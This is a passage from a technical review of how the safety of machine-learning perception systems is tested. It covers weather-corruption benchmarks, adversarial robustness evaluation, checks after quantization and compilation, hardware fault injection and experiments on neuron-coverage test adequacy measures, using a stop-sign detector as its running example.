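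Such a proof applies to a real system only insofar as the equations of motion describe it accurately. In a related benchmark, a neural network trained to imitate the motion of a small quadrotor aircraft replaces the equations. α,β-CROWN proved stability properties in 68 of 80 cases and refuted the other 12. The 68 proofs apply to this learned model, and only flight data could show how closely it matches a real quadrotor.

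## Experiments that alter the inputs or the deployed model

In these experiments, the tester changes one thing, keeps everything else the same and measures how much performance falls. The change can be anything the tester can produce, such as thick fog, photographs from another country or a different processor, whereas a proof covers only changes that someone has written as a formula, and usually small ones.

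Testers report either the score after the change or the share of the original score that remains, and the two can rank models differently. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime photographs and tested them in bad weather and at night. They measured mean average precision, counting a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box exceeded 0.5. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score, more than any other detector, while YOLO11m kept 75%. But YOLO11m scored higher than Faster R-CNN both in clear weather (0.68 against 0.56) and in bad conditions (0.51 against 0.45). A safety requirement sets a minimum score, so the score after the change decides whether a detector passes. The remaining share is more useful for identifying which conditions lower the score most.

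### Noise and weather at graded severity

The tester runs a program that adds noise, blur, rain or fog to labelled images at several strengths. One image can then serve for dozens of tests, as long as the object is still visible. A plot of score against strength shows where the model stops meeting its requirement.

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 models that estimate how many people are in a photograph. They applied 23 kinds of change, each at three strengths, to 2,432 test images from four collections. On average, blur in the distant part of the scene raised the counting error by 99%, overexposed bright areas by 86%, haze by 84% and sensor noise by 82%, but a cast shadow raised it by only 12%. In three of the four collections, the model with the lowest error on clean images did not have the lowest error on altered ones. The ranking of the changes depends partly on the strengths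 that Hasan and Peng chose, since a "moderate" haze and a "moderate" shadow need not be equally difficult.

Results for one kind of change are also a poor guide to others. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranks eleven models that plan a car's path from camera images, then ranks them again after altering the images. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, from about 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Between the original and new rankings, it was 0.85 for noise but 0.38 for snow, where 17 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. In snow, one model rose from seventh place to second and another fell from sixth to last. A team that chose a model for its results on clean or noisy images could easily have picked a poor one for snow.

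The best-known benchmark of this type, ImageNet-C (2019), applies 15 kinds of change at five strengths to everyday photographs. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the huge collections of web images used to train some models already contain plenty of noise and blur. These models' ImageNet-C scores can still show how well they classify blurred images, but no longer how well they perform under conditions absent from their training data.

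### Setting the range of change from the ODD

Benchmark strengths from 1 to 5 have no physical units, so a team has to work out which strength matches the limits of its ODD. For fog this takes only a short calculation. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as the distance over which the air removes 95% of a beam of light. If fog replaces the lost light with grey, the share of grey in the image of an object at distance *d* is

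*t* = 1 − 0.05^(*d*/*V*).

The stop-sign detector has to find signs up to 80 metres away. At that distance, *t* is 0.21 for a visibility of 1,000 metres and 0.91 for 100 metres. Testing up to *t* = 0.5 therefore supports a claim only for visibilities of about 350 metres or more. If the ODD includes thicker fog, the team has to test at higher values of *t*. If the detector fails there, the team has to narrow the ODD or relax the 80-metre requirement.

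A uniform layer of grey is a crude imitation because *t* in the same formula changes with distance. At a visibility of 100 metres, *t* is 0.91 for the sign at 80 metres but only 0.45 for a car at 20 metres. Hasan and Peng's haze does vary with distance. They also kept the contrast and colour of their artificial rain, and the brightness and colour of their snow, within ranges measured in real photographs. This makes implausible images less likely, but they acknowledge that their rankings might not hold for real weather.

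Besides changes to pixel values, the MLEAP Consortium lists changes to objects, whole scenes and scenarios, which are easier to relate to the ODD. Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing*, which sets out the requirements of the Automotive SPICE process standard, defines a test scenario as a combination of conditions, such as sunny weather on a gravel road. It calls for teams to specify how often each scenario appears in the test set. Graded tests mostly vary one condition at a time. This is a serious gap, because Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* that two changes together usually degrade performance more than either alone, so a combination such as rain at night needs its own test.

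### Worst-case changes found by search

Random noise rarely hits on the change that does most harm, so testers also search for it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the permitted range. It calculates the gradient of the model's error *L*, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the error. It moves every pixel a small step α in the harmful direction, and an operation *P* brings back any pixel that has left the range:

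*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ᵢ + α sign(∇*L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*))).

After many steps, the tester checks whether the model now gives a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the search. For a given network and range, it is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better search might cause errors on more images. The share of images for which a proof rules out such errors is a lower limit.

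The RobustBench leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four searches. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's entries with ordinary models. The most robust entry for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, scores 75.3% when the attack can change each pixel value by up to eight steps out of 255. On unaltered images it scores 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so its error rate is almost 13 times as high. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so newer methods may do better. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the 30 entries average 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% when the attack can change pixel values by up to four steps.

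A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose half of the test images can be altered within the allowed range so that the model fails, and one run of the search finds such an alteration for 60% of those images. The measured robust accuracy would be 70%, when the true value is 50%. With three independent runs, it would be about 53%.

Repeating the search does not help if every run fails for the same reason. For example, if a network first rounds each pixel value to a multiple of 16, a tiny change has no effect on its output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search has no direction to follow. Yet a change of eight steps can make any pixel round to the next multiple. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that it made several defences appear strong although the weakness remained. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that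 when the creators of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was often more than ten points lower than their developers had reported.

AutoAttack can fail too. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives each of the ten classes a dummy twin. If the model answers "dummy cat", the system reports "cat". A standard search is designed to lower the score of the true class. The easiest way to do that is to change the image so that the model picks the twin, which leaves the reported answer unchanged. DAWA instead lowers the scores of the class and its twin together. This reduced the measured robust accuracy of one such model from 58.6% to 29.5%.

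More ordinary shortcuts also weaken a search. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that software libraries often contain slower or faulty versions of published attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time, and acknowledges that the search misses some borderline images as a result. A simple check is to widen the permitted range of changes until the search can turn any image into any other. Robust accuracy should then fall to zero. If it does not, the search is faulty.

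Robust accuracy is an average, even when the search behind it is thorough. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to break. It helps to record the smallest change that broke each image and look for patterns. If dark images fail after one step and bright ones after six, the team has found a weakness that the average doesn't show.

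Searching over individual pixels tests the stop-sign detector against an attacker who can edit the camera's frames. If the operational design domain (ODD) includes weather but no such attacker, the team should instead search over fog density, glare angle and shadow position. The same search methods work on these few parameters if a program can render the resulting images realistically.

### Naturally different data

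Testing on real photographs from another place, season or source avoids the doubts about artificial fog. The team runs the unchanged model on the new data and compares the scores. Early experiments used variants of ImageNet. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes two of them: ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected much like the originals, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, scored 66.7% on the original test images, 60.9% on ImageNet-V2 and 46.1% on the sketches, according to *GRPO-TTA* (2026).

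The experiment by Mahin and colleagues is closer to the stop-sign detector. They trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from one collection, BDD100K, and tested on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another, ACDC. YOLO11m had the highest average score:

| Object | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
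| Trucks | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Buses | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Mean of the four | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The higher score for buses in fog must have another cause, because fog does not make buses easier to see. The two collections differ in their roads, vehicles and cameras, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. The same differences between collections could account for part of the losses in rain and snow. Clear daytime images from ACDC's own roads would have separated the effect of the weather from that of changing collections. The score for trucks at night is very uncertain because it depends on 22 trucks.

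Pooling all the objects hides most of the decline in detection. Mahin and colleagues report how many objects of each kind the images contain and what share of them each detector found. By these figures, Faster R-CNN found about 77% of all objects on clear days and 71% across the four adverse conditions. The decline for buses was much larger, from 58% on clear days to 25% (14 of 57) at night. Cars make up almost three quarters of the objects in the adverse images, so the pooled figure largely reflects how well the detector found cars.

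A count of improvements can mislead in the same way. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a method for making laser-based detectors more robust and reports better scores on corrupted data in 11 of 12 cases. In the remaining case, the average precision for pedestrians fell from 4.19 to 3.87 out of 100. The drop is tiny, but both scores are far too low for a detector meant to protect pedestrians.

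The detector's confidence would not necessarily reveal such failures. Mahin and colleagues measured how closely confidence matched the share of correct detections. The average mismatch for YOLO11m was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night, so its confidence appeared slightly more reliable at night. However, this measure includes only the detections that the model outputs, so a bus that it misses does not affect the result.

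### Whether gains carry over

Training against one kind of change often fails to protect a model from another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary models often misclassify, to test a version of CLIP designed for robustness. It scored 34.2%, lower than models without that design. Different kinds of attack also require different protection. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack in which accuracy fell below random guessing when models faced the worst attack for each image.

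The size of the changes is one likely reason. Training against changes of eight steps teaches a model to ignore faint patterns, but fog with a visibility of 350 metres replaces half of the light from a distant sign. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against attacks made models less robust to changes in the data, but it also finds cases where adversarial perturbations help.

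Jeon and colleagues compared over 100,000 models trained with 26 methods and found that a model that improved on one change in the data tended to do better on others. Simple alterations of the training images gave the best results overall. The study covered differences between data sets, such as an unfamiliar setting or a misleading background, rather than pixel changes found by search. Gains therefore seem more likely to carry over between broadly similar changes. A safety case still needs a test of each condition in the ODD, because a tendency across thousands of models does not establish that a particular detector works in snow.

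### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test needs only a relation that should hold between outputs, not a label for every image as in the experiments so far. The team alters each input, runs the model on both versions and counts how often the relation fails. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, report that researchers combined such relations with randomly generated inputs and found critical errors in a self-driving system's obstacle detection.

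In Sahu and Carlan's experiment, artificial snow raised a recogniser's share of missed stop signs from 3.33% to 32.6%. If the relation is that snow must not change whether the recogniser finds a sign, it would have failed for between 29.3% of the signs, the difference between the two figures, and 35.9%, their sum. The failure rate would reach the sum only if the recogniser found in the snow every sign it had missed at first. A team could have measured the failure rate without any labels and known that something was wrong.

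A metamorphic relation can be wrong. A detector shouldn't have to find a sign that fog hides completely, so the relation needs a limit on fog density. Seven of Hasan and Peng's 23 changes alter the correct answer. For example, cropping a photograph removes people, so the count should fall. They therefore corrected the labels, while a metamorphic test would have to correct the relation.

Collision avoidance allows more exact relations. If a tester mirrors an encounter so that the intruder comes from the left instead of the right, HCAS should replace "turn left" with "turn right". This holds for every encounter that is not symmetrical. When two aircraft meet exactly head-on, the mirrored encounter is identical to the original, and the network has to choose a side. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that the method's value depends on such domain knowledge.

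Differential testing also works without labels. The tester gives the same input to two systems that should agree and investigates any difference. Two models trained on the same data may share a mistake, which the comparison misses. The method is better suited to checking the conversion of a trained model, because the original model's output is the expected answer.

### Comparing the trained model with the inference model

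Automotive SPICE requires tests of both the trained and the deployed model, mainly because conversion often reduces numerical precision. Training usually stores each number in 32 bits, while many small processors work best with 8-bit integers (INT8). If the weights in a layer lie between −1.27 and 1.27, the converter can store each one as a whole number of hundredths, so 0.3749 becomes 0.37. The converter must also set a range for the values that the layers pass on, usually by running the model on a few hundred calibration images. The deployed model replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit.

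Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers with the standard settings of four tools and compared every answer on 7,854 images. When the tools kept full 32-bit arithmetic, not one answer changed. With INT8, many did. The table gives the share of changed answers, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | LiteRT | ExecuTorch | ONNX Runtime | TensorRT |
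|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.42% (−0.42) | 2.48% (−0.48) | 4.07% (−0.15) | 8.11% (−1.86) |
| DeiT tiny | 3.65% (−0.06) | did not load | 9.73% (−0.80) | did not convert |
| MobileNetV3 | 10.68% (−2.76) | 10.19% (−2.57) | 26.48% (−13.81) | 73.07% (−55.35) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.44% (−9.60) | 16.97% (−9.33) | 72.93% (−59.69) | 98.13% (−84.25) |

An accuracy test would catch the severe failures in the lower half, but not the changes in ResNet-50's predictions in ONNX Runtime. The conversion corrected 102 wrong predictions and made 114 correct ones wrong, so accuracy stayed almost the same. About 104 more images went from one wrong prediction to another.

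The stop-sign example uses TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, so the LiteRT results are the most relevant to it. If 2.42% of answers changed but the overall score still met the requirement, a team checking only that score could miss that all the newly wrong answers were for signs in fog. The team should therefore count newly missed signs separately for each condition.

When a conversion preserved accuracy, most of the answers it changed were ones where the trained model's top two classes had almost equal scores. Rane therefore built a quick check from the 200 training images with the smallest difference between those two scores. Converting ResNet-50 with LiteRT changed the answers for 51 of these images, compared with 10 of 200 random images. The check caught all 40 vision conversions that changed at least 0.5% of answers. It would flag every INT8 conversion in the table, since each changed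 more than 2%. A team using INT8 therefore also needs a limit on how many changes it will accept.

Two ONNX Runtime conversions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their 256 calibration images classified 3.44% of the test images differently. Rane used only 20 of ImageNet's thousand classes and ran the phone software on desktop processors, so the rates on a car's computer could be higher or lower.

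### Processors and compilers

The same converted file can also behave differently on different processors. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one INT8 version of ResNet-50 on several processors and compared their predictions for 1,000 images. Processors that used the same routine for integer arithmetic produced the same predictions for all 1,000. Pairs with different routines matched on 958 to 965 images, although their accuracy was about the same. With 32-bit arithmetic, every pair Shin compared matched completely. The integer sums are exact, but the routines round them differently afterwards.

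On one specialised chip, accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% because the chip's software ignored the scales stored in the file. The model still compiled and ran without an error message. Shin tested only one device of each type, but one such failure is enough to show that successful installation does not guarantee a working model.

Compilers, which translate a network into instructions for a particular chip, also introduce faults. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 artificial networks by combining pieces of real ones, and ran them on five kinds of hardware. The outputs matched those from an NVIDIA chip within a small tolerance for 99.8% of the networks on AMD hardware, 99.6% on Intel, 95% on Huawei and 86% on Apple. On Huawei and Apple hardware, about 2% of the networks failed to compile, and compilation changed the output of another 1.1%. These rates come from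 unusual networks with random inputs, so they indicate how common such faults are in the software but can't be used to estimate how many road signs a detector would miss.

Object detectors may be more sensitive than the classifiers in these experiments. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found lower agreement for detectors than for models that label every pixel. One main cause was the last processing stage, which sorts overlapping boxes and keeps only the best. If two boxes have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one remains.

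### Which results to repeat after conversion

A conversion that preserves accuracy on clean images can still change robustness. Hasan and Peng ran their tests at three levels of precision. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the relative loss from altered images by a median of 0.04 percentage points, but INT8 changed it by 1.91. The loss became smaller in 60 of 104 comparisons and larger in 44, so a fixed allowance cannot correct for the effect. Distant blur and sensor noise produced the largest differences, about six points each.

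Four-bit conversion can do more harm. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) found that it lowered the accuracy of the classifier DeiT-small by 0.9 points on ordinary images and by 5.6 points under a severe change of contrast, which they selected as one of the worst cases. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 0.15 points under one type of noise, but its file shrank by just 7%, which suggests that most of its weights were not converted.

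If a conversion keeps 32-bit arithmetic, the team can probably just compare the trained and converted models on the verification data and the altered images, and repeat the robustness tests only if the answers differ. The team should check the settings, because TensorRT's default uses a less precise format and changed up to nine of Rane's 7,854 answers. If the conversion uses 16-bit arithmetic, the team should also repeat the tests in which the trained model barely met its requirement.

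If the inference model uses eight bits or fewer, the team should repeat every robustness test that supports a claim in the safety case, under each condition separately. Metamorphic tests are easy to repeat because they need no labels. Searches for worst-case changes need more care because rounding to integers can mask the gradient. The team can run the failing inputs found for the trained model on the inference model, then search again with a method that does not use gradients. The team should repeat the weather tests even if the inference model resists attacks better than the trained model. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites a study in which lower precision made models more resistant to attacks but less resistant to natural corruptions.

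Tests of the trained model may give an early warning of failure after conversion. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compared a network that failed badly after conversion with one that did not. Before conversion, the second network also tended to be more robust to blur, noise and similar changes. This was an initial comparison of very few networks, so such tests can help a team choose between candidates but cannot replace tests after conversion. New calibration images, a new version of the converter or a different processor can change the converted model's answers, so each requires a new comparison.

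### Injecting hardware faults

Radiation or a failing memory chip can change a stored bit while the car is driving. To imitate this, a tester flips one bit in a weight or an intermediate value, runs the inference model on a fixed set of images, and compares the answers with those of the undamaged model. The tester then restores the bit and repeats the test with another bit. The most dangerous outcome is a different answer without a crash or warning.

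The damage depends greatly on which bit changes and on the number format. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the 8-bit example above, no single flip can change a weight by more than 1.28. The team therefore has to inject faults into the version that the car will run.

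*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) added random noise to the weights of language models that write program code, and the versions with reduced precision were mostly less affected. This evidence is indirect, because slight noise in all the weights is a different kind of damage from one large error in a single weight.

A network with 25 million 8-bit weights has 200 million bits, so testers can flip only a sample of them. They should report the results separately for each bit position and layer. If flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight always changed the answer and flipping any other bit never did, the average failure rate over random bits would be about 3%, which would hide the one position that needs protection. If the memory corrects single-bit errors, testers should inject faults that get past the correction, such as two flipped bits in the same word or an error in the arithmetic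 unit.

Some cars run the same network on two computers and compare the answers to detect such faults. Shin's results suggest that this could cause false alarms if the computers use different integer routines. If the routines disagreed on 4% of frames without any fault, as they did on ImageNet photographs, a camera recording thirty frames a second would cause more than one false alarm per second on average.

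## Experiments on whether test adequacy measures find faults

A team can run all the tests described so far and still not know whether part of the network's behaviour remains untested. Code coverage gives conventional testers a percentage to aim for, but it is of little use for a network. Researchers have looked for a similar number for networks, called a test adequacy measure, since the testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017. Such a measure is useful only if test sets that score higher also reveal more faults.

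### How the measures work

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test. Later measures use more detailed information about the activations. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for most of them. The examples below use either a layer of four neurons or a single neuron whose activations ranged from 0 to 10 during training.

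| Measure | What it counts | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons above the threshold for at least one test | One image activates neurons 1 and 2, another 2 and 3 | 75% |
| *k*-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's training range that the tests reach | Five sections; activations of 1, 3 and 3.5 | 40% |
| Boundary coverage | Regions below and above each training range | One activation of 11 | 50% |
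| Strong activation coverage | Only the regions above | One activation of 11 | 100% |
| Top-*k* coverage | Neurons among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test | *k* = 1; neuron 2 leads for one image, neuron 3 for another | 50% |
| Surprise coverage | Bands of distance between a test's activations and those from training | Distances from 0 to 10 in five bands; tests at 1, 1.5 and 7 | 40% |

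Surprise coverage is based on the idea that a good test set should contain inputs ranging from familiar to strange. One version measures strangeness by how unlikely an input's activations are, given the training data, and another by how far they are from those of the nearest training examples.

Input diversity does not involve the tested network at all. A separate, ready-made image network converts each test image into a list of numbers, its features. If each row of a matrix *V* holds the features of one image, the geometric diversity of the set is

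*G* = det(*VV*ᵀ),

the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the rows. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. A more similar pair, with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.36, and two identical images score 0.

In mutation testing, the tester plants faults and checks whether the test set exposes them. For a network, this can mean retraining it with a deliberate mistake, such as wrong labels on a tenth of the images. The faulty version is called a mutant, and a test set kills it if the mutant's results differ clearly from the original's. If the original detector finds 96% of the signs in a test set, a mutant that finds 88% is killed, but one that also finds 96% survives, perhaps because the set lacks images the mutant would get wrong. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Since training involves chance, the tester should train several copies of each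 version before attributing a difference to the planted mistake.

### Coverage and robustness in 2019

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the successful attacks from each method, which gave 100 networks with the originals. They measured the coverage of the standard test images on every network and compared it with the network's robustness. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer.

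Kendall's τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29, although a useful coverage measure should correlate positively with robustness. On the digits, no other coverage measure correlated significantly with robustness. On the photographs, several correlated negatively, and only strong activation coverage correlated positively, though weakly.

This comparison used the same test images on different networks, so it could not show whether one test set finds more faults than another. Dong and colleagues came a little closer to that question in a second analysis, which examined whether adversarial images that raised coverage more also led to a larger gain in robustness after retraining. The only significant relation was negative, for top-*k* coverage on the photographs.

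Dong and colleagues cautiously suggest two explanations. First, a few images can be enough to reach high neuron coverage, so the score may hardly distinguish a good network from a bad one. Second, retraining in effect produces a new network, which may have new weaknesses, whereas correcting a line of code repairs the existing program.

### Coverage, diversity and faults in 2021

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) compared test sets directly, using ordinary images instead of attacks. For each of six combinations of network and image collection, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes from 100 to 1,000 images. They then checked whether the sets with higher adequacy scores also revealed more faults.

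To count faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by their features, true class and predicted class, since several misclassified images may have the same cause. They counted each group as one fault and found between 85 and 187 faults in each network.

To check the grouping, they retrained two of the networks on most of the images in one group at a time. The first network then classified 67% of that group's remaining images correctly, compared with 28% of the images in other groups. For the second, the figures were 69% and 30%. The groups therefore seem to have partly separate causes.

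The seven coverage measures gave 210 configurations (six combinations, seven measures and five set sizes). Only 18 showed a significant positive correlation with the number of faults:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-*k* coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 3 |
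| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 0 |

At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about five positive results in 210, so the 18 found may reflect a real relation. But any such relation is too unstable to rely on. For one of the digit networks, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 with faults in sets of 100 images and +0.32 in sets of 200.

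Geometric diversity was much more consistent, though its correlations were modest. For four of the six combinations, the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.25 and 0.39. A value of 0.3 means that the sets' diversity ranks account for only about 9% of the variation in their fault ranks. A team choosing between two sets of the same size could reasonably prefer the more diverse one, but it could not conclude from a high score that few faults remain.

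The diversity score and the fault count both use features from the same image network, VGG-16, which could create a correlation between them. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, whether correctly or incorrectly classified, for two of the combinations, and tested whether sets that covered more groups also revealed more faults. They found no significant positive correlation. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the number of groups covered is a different measure from geometric diversity.

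The digit networks were also inaccurate. The LeNet-5 correctly classified 87.85% of the test digits, while Yang and colleagues report 98.93% for a LeNet-5 on the same collection. Diversity might predict faults better or worse in a network that makes few errors.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain why coverage helps with ordinary programs but fails with neural networks. Testers assume that inputs which run the same code tend to pass or fail together, so one input can represent the rest. Adversarial images break this assumption, since two images that look the same can get different answers. A network's neurons also do not correspond to separate pieces of logic as branches do.

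### The 2022 replication

Yang and colleagues repeated and extended an experiment in which Yan and colleagues compared two ways of generating tests. The first, a tool called DeepHunter, transforms images at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and keeps those that raise coverage. The second uses gradients to search directly for pixel changes that cause an error. The replication used four image datasets and nine network designs.

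To test whether coverage identifies more informative tests, Yang and colleagues divided DeepHunter's misclassified images into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained networks on each group. They found no significant difference between the resulting networks on any of eleven measures of quality, with *p*-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The lowest *p*-values leave room for a small benefit, but that possibility is not enough to justify calculating coverage.

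The gradient-based methods caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter (*p* < 0.001), but DeepHunter found failures of a different kind. Retraining on gradient-based attacks did not repair these failures and tended to make the networks worse on DeepHunter's images (*p* = 0.024). The failures persisted when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to the kinds of changes that gradient methods can make, so its ability to rotate and blur images does not fully explain them.

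### Neural Coverage and the 2026 review

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that the problem was how existing measures treat neurons. Thresholds and sections discard most of the information in an activation, and counting neurons separately ignores how the neurons in a layer work together. They set eight requirements for a better measure and proposed Neural Coverage, which meets them all. A version of the work appeared at a software engineering conference in 2023.

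For one neuron, Neural Coverage is the variance of its activations across the tests. For a layer of *m* neurons, it also includes the covariances, which show how pairs of neurons vary together:

*C* = (1/*m*²) Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each neuron with itself. Adding up the layers gives the score for the network. The measure needs no threshold, which is a real advantage. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the standard test images added 0.026 percentage points to the neuron coverage from training at one threshold and 2.15 at another.

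Yuan and colleagues compared Neural Coverage with *k*-multisection coverage on three sets of images: the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 photographs, a set of 10,000 noisy copies of only 100 photographs, and a set of 100,000 such copies. With ResNet-50, *k*-multisection coverage rose by 8.5 points for the real photographs, 27.0 for the small noisy set and 28.4 for the large one. Neural Coverage rose most for the real photographs, by 1.03, compared with 0.05 for the small noisy set and 0.47 for the large one.

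Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this is not a coverage measure in the usual sense, because extra tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is

(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100.

Two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduce it to

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5.

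The larger set includes everything in the smaller one and can only reveal as many faults or more, yet its score is lower.

Because variance can fall as tests are added, Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the tests that produce +5 and −5 are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and it rises to 62.5 after +10 and −10 are added. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling real test sets 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet.

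These gaps are too small to explain the large differences that Yuan and colleagues found between real and noisy images. They matter more in everyday use, when a team adds a few hundred photographs and wants to know whether its test set has improved, because a 5% rise on ImageNet could come entirely from the order of the files.

Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so no score indicates that a team can stop testing. Another problem is that it adds up the layers, and the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined. They recommend reporting each layer separately. They also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects more of the pattern among the neurons. They acknowledge that this replacement would not fix the main defects.

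Adding an image to a test set can also lower its geometric diversity. A single image with features (1, 0) scores 1, and adding an image with features (0.8, 0.6) lowers the score to 0.36. The 2021 study avoided this problem by comparing only sets of equal size. Geometric diversity can therefore help a team choose between sets of 500 photographs, but it can't help them decide whether 500 are enough.

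### What counts as a fault

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they count as a fault. Most work on coverage treats adversarial images as the faults to find. Yuan and colleagues, for example, assumed that a set of successful attacks should score higher than the standard test set. Neural Coverage did score higher on attacks for ResNet-50, where it increased by 1.0 with the standard set and by 22.9 with one set of attacks. Neuron coverage increased more with the standard set.

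Kim and colleagues reject the assumption behind the test. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash covers much less code than a thorough set of tests that all pass. Similarly, a set of only attacks may reveal many errors while leaving most normal driving conditions untested, so a low coverage score for it could be correct.

Kim and colleagues raised a similar objection about a third kind of set, images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Yuan and colleagues considered such a set weak because it causes no new errors. Kim and colleagues expected the alterations to bring the images closer to the point where the network's answer would change, which could make them better at exposing a faulty network. They created 101 mutants with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes. The standard test set killed 44 and the altered images killed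 46. A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the idea that they must be much worse.

How a fault is defined also determines whether diversity looks useful. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of misclassified images and either diversity or coverage. Diversity showed an advantage only when they counted groups of errors.

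Counting failures and counting their distinct causes are both useful. Suppose one test set contains 50 missed stop signs, all half hidden by the same kind of hedge, and another contains ten missed signs with ten different causes. The second set gives developers more problems to fix. But if hedges like this are common on British roads, the first problem may account for more missed signs in use than the other ten together. A safety requirement such as "find the sign in 95% of frames" limits the number of failures, regardless of how many causes they have.

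Mutants come closest to the faults that conventional testers look for, because the exact mistake in each one is known. Kim and colleagues recommend using mutants to compare measures until researchers have a large collection of real faults. They also propose building each test set by adding tests to the previous one, so that the order of strength is clear. It is still uncertain whether planted mistakes resemble the ones that developers overlook.

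### Using the measures to generate tests

A measure that cannot certify a test set may still help a program search for new tests. The program transforms an image, keeps the new version if the score rises, and continues from there. It needs only a rough indication of which images are unusual, so it does not matter that the measure has no maximum. Kim and colleagues accept this use of Neural Coverage, apart from the problem of falling scores, and describe that part of the original study as properly designed.

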